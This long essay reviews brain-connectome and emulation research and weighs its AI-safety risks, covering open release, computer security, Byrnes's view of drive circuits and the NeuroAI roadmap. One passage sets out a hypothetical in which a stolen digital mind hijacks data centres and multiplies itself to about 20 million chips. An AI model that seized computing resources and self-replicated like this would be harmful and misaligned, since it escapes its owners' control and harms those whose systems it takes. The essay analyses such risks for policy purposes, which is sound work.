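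Two papers from October 2026 give further reasons for caution. *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* concerns the circuit that tracks which way a fly is facing. Its full title adds that differences between reconstructions "break trained circuit models", so a model may depend on one team's tracing as much as on the fly's brain. *FlyHack* stress-tests Lappalainen's network against other kinds of model. According to the paper, such comparisons don't isolate the effect of the wiring, because the models also differ in their feedback loops, shared parameters and training schedules.

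That warning applies to most attempts to use fly wiring for AI. *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks* (2026) states its main result in its title. It cites work applying the idea to word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent words), control of a simulated fly's walking body, and robot navigation using "fly brain topology". The robot work comes closest to the military worry about insect navigation. The code behind *Structure alone supports efficient visual computation in the Drosophila visual system* includes a package for training the fly's wiring on other tasks.

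An AI developer would want to know whether a network with the fly's wiring performs better than a conventional network with the same number of parameters and the same training, and whether it performs better than a copy with scrambled connections. Learning a task shows only that the wiring is usable, since networks of many designs can learn the same task. The accuracy scores for Shiu's and Lappalainen's models don't answer either question, because they measure how closely the models match real flies.

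*Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026) models both the brain and the nerve cord, which carries commands to the legs and wings. Claude models wrote parts of its code. As AI does more of the programming, a public brain map becomes useful to people who could not have programmed a simulation themselves.

### How authors answer a question about misuse

Researchers who submit papers to NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, state on a checklist whether the paper describes safeguards for releasing data or models with "a high risk for misuse". The checklist's examples are language models, image generators and datasets scraped from the internet. Researchers answer yes, no or not applicable, and add a short reason. "Not applicable" means that the paper poses no such risk. For riskier releases, the guidelines suggest conditions of use or restricted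 access, which holders of human brain recordings also often require.

Liew's fly paper answers "not applicable". So does *Neural Circuit Architectural Priors for Rat Locomotion* (Bhattasali, Cui and colleagues, 2026), which describes a simulated rat that walks under the control of a circuit modelled on the spinal cord. *A theory of neural emulators* (Mitelut, 2024) also gives this answer. It argues that a network trained on enough brain recordings and behavioural data could reproduce an animal's actions, and perhaps its consciousness.

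| Paper | What it releases | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Liew and colleagues | Full code and data | No release that poses a risk of misuse; simulations of public data only |
| Bhattasali and colleagues | Simulated rat body, circuit model and training code | No foreseeable misuse risk |
| Mitelut | Nothing; the paper has no experiments | No immediate risks |

Liew and colleagues write that they release no models, datasets or tools "that pose a risk of misuse". Their appendix links to the full code and data, so they must mean that what they release is harmless, but they give little argument for this. Under a separate question about good and bad effects on society, they name one benefit, that small biological circuits could inspire lightweight AI. Critics who think partial emulations will speed up AI see this as the danger.

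Bhattasali and colleagues see no direct path from their rat to a harmful application. But an earlier version of their circuit controlled a simplified four-legged body, and they compare the rat's limbs with those of a four-legged robot. They may well be right, because walking robots have plenty of harmless uses and engineers already have other ways to control them. Their answer is only one line, though, so a reader can't tell whether they considered robots.

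Mitelut's answer is easy to defend because the paper releases nothing that would need safeguards. But the answer covers only what is "immediate", which leaves out most of what would matter if the theory were correct. Mitelut calculates that recording 15 rodents for two years would produce about as much training data as GPT-4 is estimated to have used.

These answers show that the authors were asked the question and declared no serious risk. They don't show that anyone with relevant expertise looked for one. The question also sets a high bar and applies to one paper at a time, so authors could all answer it honestly while their field slowly advanced AI. It doesn't cover marginal risk either. Shiu's and Lappalainen's models were published in *Nature*, so they didn't go through the NeurIPS process.

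### How far emulation has come

Shiu also co-wrote *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* with Zanichelli and three others. The report rates existing simulations from 0 to 3 on ten dimensions and finds none that scores highly on all of them. Worm models reproduce basic behaviours in a simulated body, and fly models predict circuit activity in feeding and grooming. Zebrafish models reproduce some eye movements and the fish's response to a moving scene. For mice and humans there are only proofs of concept.

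Shiu's fly brain model includes 91% of the neurons in the finished map, enough to count as "whole" under the report's 90% threshold, and its wiring comes from a real animal. Its connections are completely static, which is the lowest level on the report's plasticity scale; the highest is the growth and pruning of new connections. The model also ranks lowest on neuromodulation. The report leaves open which of these biological details a faithful emulation needs.

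Some of the obstacles are temporary. The cost of mapping one neuron fell from an estimated $16,500 for the first worm map to about $100 in recent zebrafish projects. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation and hope their report will attract more.

Zanichelli and colleagues published everything behind their report: 24 datasets with 2,086 data points, all the figures, and the code of a calculator that estimates the cost of an emulation project. They say on the project page that this lets anyone check the numbers and propose corrections. The datasets mostly summarise what other laboratories have already achieved, so they add little for someone trying to copy a brain circuit. The calculator is more useful to a funder deciding whether to start a project. The report leaves ethical and social questions aside, so the decision to release this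 material does not rest on any published assessment of the risks.

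## Eckersley and Sandberg's case for open brain emulation

Eleven years before that report, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) did assess the risks in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, asking whether emulation could be catastrophic and what policy could do to make it safer. Peter Eckersley was a computer scientist, and Anders Sandberg had co-written the 2008 study *Whole Brain Emulation*. Their paper came out in April 2014 in the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), in an issue on brain emulation and connectomics dated December 2013.

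Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively conclude that developing emulation with open scientific methods and free, open-source software would be good policy. This recommendation covers methods and code, and doesn't imply that people's brain scans should be public too. They think the danger of emulation depends on the order in which the necessary technologies arrive, and that the case for openness depends on computer security.

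### Why sooner might be safer

Eckersley and Sandberg think emulation would be safer if it came sooner, because processors would be slower and its impact more gradual. An emulation is software, so once one works, the available hardware determines how many copies can run and how fast. If chips were scarce and slow, there would be only a few emulations, perhaps thinking more slowly than people, and governments and employers would have years to adjust. If emulation came when chips were plentiful, millions of fast digital workers could appear within months.

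*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 essay, roughly estimates that running one human emulation at natural speed would take the equivalent of 10,000 to 40,000 H100s (AI chips that Nvidia launched in 2022), mainly because the state of every synapse has to fit in memory. The author made the estimates with Claude's help. The table uses the essay's central figure of 20,000 and the chip totals it takes from the AI 2027 forecast.

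| End of year | World's AI chips, in H100-equivalents | Emulations on all of them | Emulations on 1% of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 18 million | 900 | 9 |
| 2026 | 40 million | 2,000 | 20 |
| 2027 | 100 million | 5,000 | 50 |

If the world's stock of computing power doubled every two years after 2027, a sharp slowdown, it could run about 2.5 million emulations by the end of 2045. An emulation that worked today would barely affect the labour market, but one that arrived in 20 years could change it quickly.

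A late arrival need not be sudden, though. In *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, Sandberg (2014) simulated many possible futures with different funding, scanning technology, neuroscience and computing power. In the model, emulation has a significant chance of arriving before 2064 if it is feasible at all. It tended to arrive early when a coarse emulation was good enough, while later arrivals were more likely to run into limits on computing. If an emulation has to include molecular detail, computing power may still be the bottleneck in the 2060s, in which case the first emulations would again be slow and few.

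The current bottleneck is scanning and neuroscience. By the essay's figures, enough chips already exist to run about 2,000 emulations, but there are no emulations to run. The supply of chips will grow anyway, so bringing emulation forward means speeding up those two fields. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues against this, predicting that AI developers would use the partial results first.

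### Scanning brains before understanding them

Eckersley and Sandberg also suggest that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because the initial population of emulations would then be larger. They call this prediction weaker and more dependent on the scenario.

Suppose laboratories have scanned 1,000 volunteers by the time someone works out how to run the scans. All 1,000 can then become emulations at almost the same time. If someone works out how to run scans before any are finished, the first finished scan produces one emulation, and its owner can fill every available chip with copies of that person. The larger group might be safer because no single owner would control it and one person's flaws would not recur in every copy.

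The 2026 essay gives some support for this. Its author thinks that most differences between people lie in their brains' wiring and that the rules by which neurons change are largely shared, so the work of finding those rules would mostly need to be done only once. After that, any good scan in storage would become usable.

But the essay also gives a strong reason not to scan first. A team that doesn't yet know which molecules matter could fail to record one of them, and the scan would already have destroyed the brain. The author would want at least one complete mouse brain, and probably many, before anyone tried a human. Cost is another obstacle. Scanning one human brain in a year would take around 16,000 microscopes, with $1–2 billion of parts, and 1,000 to 2,000 people to process the tissue. It therefore seems unlikely that anyone would build a library of 1,000 scans before knowing how to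 use them.

Many scans might not produce many different minds either. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine a company called OpenMind that scans thousands of volunteers, averages the scans into a single emulation named Emma, and sells copies of her. If the first real emulations are also composites, as Schons expects, scanning first would increase the number of contributors but not the variety of emulations.

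### The computer-security condition

Eckersley and Sandberg base their security argument on property rights in CPU cycles, meaning an owner's ability to decide what a computer's processor works on. They consider emulation comparatively safe if these rights are essentially enforceable, but more likely to destabilise relations between states if cycles are easy to steal.

The economics of copying help explain why theft would matter so much. The economist Robin Hanson, in Gizmodo's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, argues that when people can make emulations quickly, the wage for each type of job must fall to

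wage = *h* + *T*/*n* + *p*

where *h* is the cost of the hardware for one emulation, *T* is the cost of training one for the job, *n* is the number of trained copies and *p* is whatever extra pay it takes to get two emulations to compete for the work. If training costs $1 million and the owner makes 10,000 copies, *T*/*n* is only $100. Hardware is then most of the cost, and someone who steals the hardware gets skilled labour almost free. At present *h* would be enormous. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* puts it at $20,000 to $80,000 an hour, so hardly anyone would pay for an emulated worker.

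Eckersley and Sandberg argue that openness would make brain emulation technology safer if the computers running emulations can be kept secure, but may make it more dangerous if insecurity is deep and unavoidable. Two hypothetical cases show how the same release could have either effect.

In the first scenario, a university publishes its emulation software, along with a scan of a volunteer who is a talented programmer. Data centres are secure. Hospitals, companies and governments in many countries each run a few copies, so none has a decisive lead. Outside researchers read the code and find a mistake that has been causing the emulation distress. A criminal gang also downloads everything, but it has to rent 20,000 chips for each copy, which is expensive and hard to hide.

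The paper has a scenario called "The Attacker Always Wins", according to *Link; Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, a discussion on the forum of a science-fiction project. If attackers had the upper hand, the gang could break into a data centre, run a copy of the programmer there and use it to break into others. If each copy captured enough chips for one more copy every month, one copy would become 1,024 after ten months. At 20,000 chips each, they would occupy about 20 million chips, half the world's stock in 2026.

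Governments could do the same to each other. A commentary from ORF (2026), an Indian think tank, warns that digitised minds in military systems could make decisions faster than people and raise the risk of escalation. It adds that running identical minds in several places makes it harder to say who is responsible for what they do. Stolen copies would make responsibility even harder to assign.

The pessimistic half of the condition has a problem. If computers are so insecure that a gang can take over data centres, the gang can probably also break into the university and steal unpublished files. Secrecy would then only delay the gang. The delay could be useful, because the essay estimates that the wiring data for one human brain would fill a few petabytes, and three petabytes take about four weeks to copy over a 10-gigabit connection. The software would be far smaller and so quicker to copy.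 A laboratory worried about theft would therefore gain more from keeping its scans offline than from hiding its code.

### Computer security now

Eckersley and Sandberg lean towards openness because some arguments suggest that computers can be made secure enough. Since 2014, AI models have become able to find flaws in widely used software and write attacks that exploit them. Software owners can use the same models to find and fix flaws, starting before the software goes live. Once the code is public, attackers can search it too, but so can volunteers who report what they find. It isn't yet clear whether attackers or defenders benefit more, so it remains unsettled whether computers can be made secure enough.

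Experience with other open software is only a limited guide to whether brain emulation software should be open. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on open AI, quotes the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency as describing a general consensus that the benefits of open security tools to defenders outweigh the harm attackers do with them. One reason the agency gives is that attackers will often get the tools anyway. But emulation software would not protect the people who install it, as security tools do, and if only one laboratory had built a working emulation, attackers could not easily get one elsewhere.

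*Computing Under Occupation*, a paper on computer security, makes the pessimistic assumption that attackers will outpace defenders and that organised gangs will control a large share of all computers. It examines whether defenders could make hijacked machines less profitable instead of trying to keep every intruder out. Emulation would make that strategy harder, because a machine that can do skilled work is worth much more to a thief than one that can only send spam.

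Hijacked home computers would be poorly suited to running an emulation, however. Twenty thousand H100s have as much memory as 100,000 office PCs with 16 gigabytes each, and the parts of an emulated brain would need to exchange signals constantly. Early emulations would therefore need large data centres, and only a limited number of sites would have to be secure. As chips improved, emulations could run on less hardware and this protection would weaken, which is another reason to want emulation to arrive early.

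### AI has advanced without emulation

Deep learning has made AI very capable without anyone copying a brain. Bradley and Saad describe progress towards detailed human emulation as modest by comparison, and say that such emulation may not be feasible for decades, if ever. The 2026 essay predicts that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people in all areas, will probably arrive within five to ten years, and sees almost no chance of a human emulation before then. Even with superintelligent AI directing the work, preparing tissue, testing on mice and scanning a human brain would take about six months at best, and more likely over a year.

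Progress in AI weakens the argument for developing emulation quickly. Slow early emulations were supposed to give society time to adapt to digital workers, but AI is already bringing that change. Emulations would also have to compete with AI for the same chips. And if AI automates most of the research, emulation could arrive suddenly when fast hardware is already plentiful, the outcome Eckersley and Sandberg hoped to avoid.

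It also makes the security condition harder to meet. A member of the science-fiction forum pointed out that a highly competent AI could probably hack or enslave an emulation easily. Defenders would have to keep out AI attackers from the start, although they would also have AI to help them.

On the other hand, people's safety may depend less on emulation policy than it seemed to in 2014. Carboncopies' *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* reports a discussion in which Sandberg and the neuroscientist Randal Koene concluded that emulation research would not necessarily help AI much, because researchers could copy a brain without understanding its algorithms.

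### Minds that anyone could copy

Open release could also harm the emulations themselves. In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) considers how people should treat them and proposes judging the treatment of virtual animals by analogy with real ones. Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* raises one of the harder questions, whether it is ethical to make a digital mind suffer and die if one can revive it and delete the memory.

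Nobody knows whether an emulation would feel anything. *Replication Ethics* (2017) points out that even a successful emulation of a human brain might not be conscious, and that a conscious one might not be the same person as the original. Sandberg advises assuming, as a precaution, that an emulation could have every mental property of the brain it came from.

If that assumption is right, emulations would be unusually easy to harm. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, quotes Sandberg's warning that "anybody with access to the system" could erase or change them, and that they could suffer "undetectable violations such as illicit copying". Chomanski borrows a definition under which one being is vulnerable to another if it needs something to flourish that only the other can provide, and the other is free to refuse. An emulation needs a computer to exist, so it is vulnerable in this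 sense to whoever owns the computer.

Chomanski illustrates the problem with a genie who offers to turn a frozen embryo into a child, but implants a device that lets one man, Balthasar, alter the child's personality or kill the child at the press of a button. Accepting the offer is permissible in a world where everyone always acts justly, but clearly wrong in one where people enjoy cruelty. Open release gives this kind of power over an emulation to everyone with enough chips to run it, and the laboratory that publishes the file cannot choose who they are.

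Chomanski thinks many competing institutions would protect emulations better than one central authority, because a being with several independent sources of what it needs is less dependent on any one of them. This reasoning doesn't support open publication, which lets more people own a copy of an emulation but doesn't let any copy leave a cruel owner for a kinder one. Emulations could do that only if they had a right to move and somewhere to go.

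Bradley and Saad's story of Emma illustrates how even a careful owner might wrong an emulation. To make her safe and useful, OpenMind, the company that owns her, erases her memory, deceives her about whether she has escaped, and induces fear whenever she has unwanted thoughts. Bradley and Saad count ten wrongs: her creation for the company's purposes, the destruction of her copies, suffering, deception, brainwashing, surveillance, exploitation, confinement, the stunting of her abilities, and the denial of political rights. Several of these are standard safety measures. Confinement and surveillance, for example, protect people from a dangerous emulation but wrong the emulation if it is conscious.

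The same conflict affects the security condition. Enforceable property rights in computing keep thieves from running stolen copies, but they also give the legal owner of a machine complete control over the copies on it. Secure computers could therefore make emulation safer for people without making the emulations any safer, unless the law limited what owners could do.

Developing an emulation would cost far more than running one, so its creator could profit by selling its services on a large scale. Bradley and Saad note that open-sourcing would change how copies spread. Users would pay only for hardware, and the developer could not withdraw a copy from someone who mistreated it. Openness would help Emma in one way, by letting outsiders inspect how she was made. In the story, the employees who object tend to leave quietly.

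Hardware would limit the amount of mistreatment, as it would limit the economic impact. OpenMind puts Emma through about 10 million subjective years of refinement in just under two years. If every AI chip in the world in 2026 ran emulations at five times natural speed, the fastest the essay expects, the emulations would together live through about 20,000 subjective years in two years. But a file published while chips were scarce would still be available after the shortage ended.

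## Byrnes's case that brain wiring maps help AI safety more than AI capability

Eckersley and Sandberg wrote about finished emulations. Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, looked at a much earlier step, the mapping of brain wiring. In *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*, Byrnes (2023) argues that better mapping technology would make the arrival of AGI more likely to go well. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, such as the risk that AI kills everyone.)

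In the post, Byrnes applies differential technology development, the policy of speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones so that the protective ones arrive first. For brain data, this means guessing how neuroscience and AI will affect each other over decades, and he hopes only to do better than chance.

### Drives first, learning algorithms last

Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. The cortex, striatum, cerebellum and thalamus run large learning algorithms that start with very little knowledge and gain it through experience. The hypothalamus and brainstem hold innate drives such as hunger and, Byrnes thinks, the social instincts behind compassion and morality. These evolved circuits send the learning parts the rewards and other signals that determine what an animal learns. *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, a 2024 roadmap by Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, reports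 Byrnes's rough estimate that 96% of the brain learns from scratch.

If engineers work out how the cortex learns before anyone understands the drives, they could build an AI that learns as well as a person does without knowing how to make it care about people. Understanding the drives first would give them a working example to copy and edit. Byrnes therefore wants neuroscientists to understand the drives first and the cortex as late as possible. The delay would also give researchers more time to work on alignment, which means making AI pursue the goals its makers intend.

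Byrnes says that almost all the best neuroscientists with a knack for AI study the cortex, striatum and cerebellum, and look at the deep structures only where those structures feed reward signals into the learning parts. He also thinks the cortex is easier to understand, because its structure repeats.

Wiring maps could help correct this. In machine-learning terms, a map of cortex mostly records trained weights and gives only indirect information about the algorithm that produced them. Neuroscientists already have a huge literature on the structure of the cortex, as well as the MICrONS map of a block of it, so Byrnes expects further cortex maps to add little. The hypothalamus and brainstem contain hundreds of one-off circuits that each do a specific job, and a wiring map would show how they are built. Researchers rarely trace such circuits unless a disease gives them a reason to. They know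 a lot about the hunger circuits, for example, because of obesity. Cheap maps would show the wiring of many others, though researchers would still have to interpret the maps and run follow-up experiments.

Byrnes's last reason is that a human connectome might help brain emulations arrive before other forms of AGI. Like the critics of emulation research, he thinks AI developers would probably be the first to use the understanding of the brain that emulation requires. But if a complete human connectome already existed, a team that worked out the brain's learning algorithm could start on an emulation immediately. With effort and luck, emulations might then arrive a year or two before other forms of AGI. Emulated people could work on alignment, or do the jobs that would otherwise create demand for AGI, which would make AGI easier to ban.

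This part of the case depends on the team keeping the learning algorithm secret, because anyone could use a published algorithm to build AGI without waiting for an emulation. Byrnes's plan is compatible with releasing a connectome openly, but not with publishing how the cortex learns. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* says that connectomics may be an exception to its own argument, and cites Byrnes's post.

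### Release by brain region and type of data

Byrnes discusses whether to speed up brain mapping, not who should get the data. But his argument implies a release policy based on how much each dataset would teach people about drives and how much it would teach them about the cortex's learning algorithm. The table applies both tests, and its recommendations are inferences from his argument.

| Type of data | Hypothalamus and brainstem | Cortex, striatum and cerebellum |
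|---|---|---|
| Wiring map | Publish: it shows the drive circuits | Publish: it mostly records what the animal had learned |
| Wiring map with receptors and signalling molecules | Publish: the wiring alone leaves gaps | Review first: the labels may show where learning signals act |
| Repeated recordings during learning | Publish: they show what the brain rewards | Consider holding back: they could reveal the learning rule |

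The policy is hard to apply to circuits that span both parts of the brain. In songbirds, dopamine neurons fire more when a practised note sounds better than the bird expected. The bird judges the note against its tutor's song, and Mineault and colleagues explain that this comparison comes from cortical areas that have learned that song. Publishing only the deep structures would leave out half of this reward circuit, while publishing the whole circuit would also show how reward reaches the part of the brain that learns.

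Another difficulty is that mapping tools work on any brain region. If the researchers who are best at algorithms prefer the cortex, they will probably use cheaper tools there. On Byrnes's view, this would do little harm but also little for safety. To get the safety benefit, somebody would have to pay for maps of the deep regions in particular.

### Wiring combined with recordings

Recordings of neural activity might supply what a wiring map lacks, and MICrONS and the zebrafish project each have recordings and a wiring map from the same animal. Ding, Fahey and colleagues (2025) derived a wiring rule from the MICrONS data in *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*. The rule describes which cells connect, but more than one learning rule could produce that pattern.

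Take two simple candidates:

Rule A: change in *w* = 0.1 × *x* × *y*

Rule B: change in *w* = 0.1 × *x* × (*t* − *y*)

Here *w* is the strength of a synapse, *x* is the activity of the sending cell, *y* is the activity of the receiving cell, and *t* is the activity that the task calls for. If two cells should respond to the same pictures, both rules strengthen the connection between them, so a map made afterwards shows similar cells connected under either rule. The rules differ when the receiving cell's activity already matches what the task calls for. If *x*, *y* and *t* all equal 1, rule A adds 0.1 to *w* and rule B adds nothing. To see this difference, a researcher has to measure the same synapse before and after a known experience, but MICrONS has only one measurement of each synapse.

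So Byrnes's claim looks right for MICrONS, but it would be weaker for a dataset that followed synapses through an animal's training. A map published today could also reveal more later if AI learns to predict some of a cell's electrical and chemical properties from its structure, as Mineault and colleagues hope.

Neuroscientists are still discovering how brains learn. Quanta Magazine's *What's up in Brains* lists an April 2026 article on a new type of plasticity, which rewires the brain after a single experience and shows that "fire together, wire together" is incomplete. IARPA wanted software that could learn from one example, so AI developers would probably be more interested in a detailed account of such a mechanism than in another wiring map.

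A map may also show how a learning system is laid out. The connectome of a fly larva has 3,016 neurons, and 73% of its most connected cells either receive signals from the learning centre or send them to the dopamine neurons that drive learning. Axios' *Maggot brain map provides clues about learning* (2023) suggested that the circuits could help AI learn and process information with less energy. Byrnes's contrast between learned weights and learning algorithms leaves out architecture, the layout of a network before training, which a map might also supply. *Structure alone supports efficient visual computation in the Drosophila visual system* tests the adult fly's wiring as an architecture by comparing it with randomised wiring.

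### Does the brain divide this way?

Support for Byrnes's division has grown since 2023, though much of it comes from people close to the idea. Adam Marblestone, who commented on a draft of the post and later co-wrote the NeuroAI roadmap, defends it in the Asterisk article *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*. He also calls the theory "far from validated in its details".

The best new evidence comes from counts of cell types. Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, use atlases of the mouse brain that sort neurons by which genes are active. The cortex and cerebellum contain the most neurons, but the hypothalamus, brainstem and nearby deep regions contain the greatest variety. Chen and Macosko describe the pattern with a power law:

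number of cell types ∝ (number of neurons)ᵅ

A region with twice as many neurons has less than twice as many cell types in the learning regions, where α is below 1, and more than twice as many in the regions that hold drives, where α is above 1. We would expect this pattern if evolution enlarged the learning regions by copying a standard unit, and built drives and reflexes by adding new cell types.

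But cell counts can't show what the extra types do. Chen and Macosko's example is swallowing, which requires a brainstem circuit to coordinate dozens of muscles with breathing. A region could have many cell types for jobs like this and few for kindness. Marblestone describes two mouse studies that provide more direct evidence. One found neurons in the hypothalamus that make an isolated mouse seek company, and the other found a circuit there that controls mating. Neither shows where human compassion comes from, and Byrnes worries that human social drives may differ even from those of chimpanzees.

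The border between the two parts isn't sharp either. Chen and Macosko note that the drives change with puberty, body fat and social rank. They compare these changes to updating a variable in a program and distinguish them from the cortex's gradual learning.

Byrnes's argument also depends on what kind of AI arrives first. In 2023 he expected large language models to plateau before they could radically transform the world. They have kept improving, and little of their design comes from the brain. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Brain-like AGI and why it's Dangerous (with Steven Byrnes)* (2025), he was still discussing brain-inspired approaches as perhaps the most plausible route to AGI. Marblestone accepts that if language models are enough, Byrnes's theory has little relevance to AI safety. In that case wiring maps would do less good than Byrnes hopes, and a leak of the cortex's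 learning algorithm would also do less harm.

### Misusing a map of drives

Knowledge of the brain's drives could also make AI more capable, though Byrnes treats it as the safe kind. Marblestone divides modern AI into architectures, learning rules and training signals (the rewards and errors a network learns from), and thinks developers have largely mastered the first two. On this view, AI developers have the most left to learn from the brain's drives. Animals, for example, get internal rewards for play and exploration, which help them acquire skills they will need later. A better reward for exploring might help an AI learn faster without making it kinder.

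A full map of drives would also include the bad ones. Mineault and colleagues want to copy the desirable drives and leave out aggression and power-seeking, but a developer building an autonomous weapon could use the same map to do the opposite.

People's own drives are another possible target. Chen and Macosko cite experiments in which stimulating particular cells made rodents thirsty, nauseous or short of air, and cases in which electrically stimulating deep brain regions made people feel despair, shame or extreme generosity. A better map could help someone design a drug that causes one of these states. But it wouldn't show how to get the drug to the right cells. Drug makers would also use the same knowledge to treat obesity or depression.

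A connectome seems to add little to the risks from advertising and propaganda. Chen and Macosko point out that processed sugar, addictive drugs and social media already hijack innate drives, and their makers achieved this without one.

### Replies to the post

Several replies to Byrnes's post were about timing. Byrnes had written that he was "not crazy to hope" for maps of whole primate brains in the 2020s and whole human brains in the 2030s. A software engineer from the Princeton laboratory behind the fly map replied that even mapping a mouse brain within about a decade would be optimistic, mainly because people still have to correct the tracing. The engineer expected primate maps to take a few decades, and AGI to arrive by other means well before emulation.

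Byrnes replied that he only meant that his dates were possible. He pointed to barcoding, a method that the non-profit E11 Bio is developing. It gives each neuron its own molecular label so that software can recognise the neuron from one section to the next. With three years of the 2020s left, the largest finished map is still that of a fly, so the engineer's estimate looks much more accurate.

Another reader pointed out that scientists have known the wiring of the worm C. elegans since 1986 but haven't managed to emulate it. Byrnes agreed that getting from a map to an emulation is the hard part for the worm, but thinks a human emulation might be easier in some ways. A more favourable reader added a benefit he had missed: an AI could study an emulation to learn what people value, even if the emulation ran too slowly for any other use.

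### The Foresight workshop

Three weeks after Byrnes's post, 30 researchers met near Oxford to discuss whether faster progress on emulation could make AI safer. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), the report of the meeting, mentions the concern that the neuroscience behind emulation might boost AGI without helping safety, and says that in earlier discussions there was "no consensus on this issue". At the workshop, participants voted on which projects to fund, not on this concern, and were informally surveyed about the timing and dangers of AGI.

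The report warns in its closing notes that understanding the core of human cognition might speed up AI, and that some neurotechnology could lead to the rapid creation of non-human intelligence. It also lists possible benefits, including emulated people who help solve the alignment problem.

Lisa Thiergart, an alignment researcher, came closest to addressing open release when she argued that technical insights from emulation research might need to stay confidential, and that people should look for more cautious ways to share information about advanced technology. The report doesn't say which insights she meant. Under Byrnes's division, the cortex's learning algorithm would be the first candidate for confidentiality.

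First prize, worth $3,000, went to a survey of scanning methods, second to a plan to emulate the simplest possible set of neurons, and third to a project on brain-computer interfaces for AI safety. None of the three projects was about what to publish. Niccolò Zanichelli, one of the participants, later co-wrote both the NeuroAI roadmap and *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*.

### What the NeuroAI roadmap hopes to gain

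The roadmap, published in November 2024, evaluates seven ways neuroscience might make AI safer. It summarises Byrnes's proposal without evaluating it separately, because his proposal overlaps with the others.

One hope is for AI that is harder to fool. An attacker can alter a photograph of a chihuahua so slightly that no person would notice, and a vision network will confidently label it a microwave. Animals' visual systems are much more robust, so Mineault and colleagues want to train networks to predict the activity of real neurons and then work out what makes the neurons' responses stable. From ten earlier studies, they fitted a curve for how prediction improves with recording time:

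share of predictable activity explained = σ(*a* log *t* + *c*)

Here *t* is the recording time, *a* and *c* are constants fitted to the data, and σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. They estimate that researchers would need 8 hours of recordings to reach 80% in a mouse's primary visual cortex, 3 hours in a macaque's, and 26 hours in a later visual area of the macaque. These are best-case figures, because the test images resembled the training images.

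Another hope, closer to Byrnes's, is to find the brain's reward function. Many neuroscientists think that some dopamine neurons report a prediction error δ:

δ = *r* + γ*V*(after) − *V*(before)

where *r* is the reward, *V* is how much future reward the animal expects before or after an event, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that discounts the future. Rearranging gives

*r* = δ + *V*(before) − γ*V*(after)

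If δ is 0.3, γ is 0.9 and expected reward *V* falls from 0.5 to 0.4, the reward *r* was 0.3 + 0.5 − 0.36 = 0.44. In practice researchers would have to estimate *V* from behaviour, and *r* keeps changing, since water is very rewarding to a thirsty animal but not to a sated one. Mineault and colleagues see a safety benefit in drives that fade like this, because an AI with such drives that was told to make paperclips would stop after a while instead of turning the whole world into paperclips.

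Another option is to train AI directly on human brain recordings, but the evidence for this is weak. One team trained language models on scans of people making moral decisions and found no benefit, possibly because it had too little data. People's ordinary behaviour conveys about 10 bits of information a second, while the best fMRI result in the roadmap's survey is about 7. Asking people questions is also far cheaper than scanning them, so brain data would be worth the expense only if it contained something that people can't or won't report.

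### Side effects on capability

Mineault and colleagues say they prefer approaches that help safety without drastically increasing capability, and warn that some ways of copying the brain could increase risk. They apply this test unevenly. When they evaluate reward inference, they list five obstacles, all about whether the method would work. Some of the safety benefits they describe, such as learning from a few examples and coping with unfamiliar situations, also improve capability.

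Their recommendations favour the data that Byrnes's argument does least to justify. They want the number of neurons that electrodes can record at once to double every two years instead of every 5.2, and they propose a simulation of the whole mouse cortex. Both could help researchers study how the cortex learns. They could still be worthwhile, but not for the reasons Byrnes gives for welcoming wiring maps.

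### A plan to map five mammals

Marblestone and Andrew Payne, a fellow author of the roadmap, have since proposed a project much closer to Byrnes's priorities. In *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, they ask the US Congress for $150 million over five years to map five whole brains and publish the results openly. They argue that the blocks of cortex mapped so far leave out the deep structures most relevant to reward, self-control and social behaviour. Payne had earlier given a talk on the subject, *Connectomics & AI Safety @ Whole Brain Emulation Workshop 2024*.

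They chose the animals for their contrasting social lives: a male and a female mouse, a prairie vole (which forms lasting pairs), a territorial tree shrew, and a naked mole-rat (which lives in cooperative colonies). A circuit that appears in the vole but not in the mouse might be involved in bonding. But with only one brain for most of the species, differences between species would be hard to distinguish from differences between individuals.

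Marblestone and Payne have a stake in the plan because the project would use methods from E11 Bio. Payne runs E11 Bio, and Marblestone co-founded Convergent Research, the organisation behind it. They also promise gains beyond safety, saying the maps could provide a template for energy-efficient computer chips. In its final year, the project would hold a workshop with IARPA and DARPA, the US intelligence and military research agencies, partly to plan brain-inspired hardware.

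The proposal includes no review of what to release, and its timetable doesn't follow Byrnes's order. The team would finish a complete map of the male mouse brain, including the cortex, by the end of the second year, and concentrate on labelling the reward circuits in the third. This order matters little if Byrnes is right that cortical wiring reveals little about learning, but if he is wrong, AI developers would have the cortical map before safety researchers had the labelled reward circuits.

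## The 2026 case against brain emulation research, and an estimate of its effect on AI

Byrnes welcomes wiring maps but is wary of most other work towards emulation. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* goes further. Its author fears that AI developers will use the results of such work long before anyone finishes an emulation. The post appeared some time after early June 2026 on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, where people debate AI risk. Readers were discussing it after 9 November, because one of them mentions a model that Anthropic released that day. The author appears to be Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, an AI alignment researcher, because the author's comments link to notes under the username TsviBT and a reader mentions the author's part in a paper on logical induction that Benson-Tilsen co-wrote.

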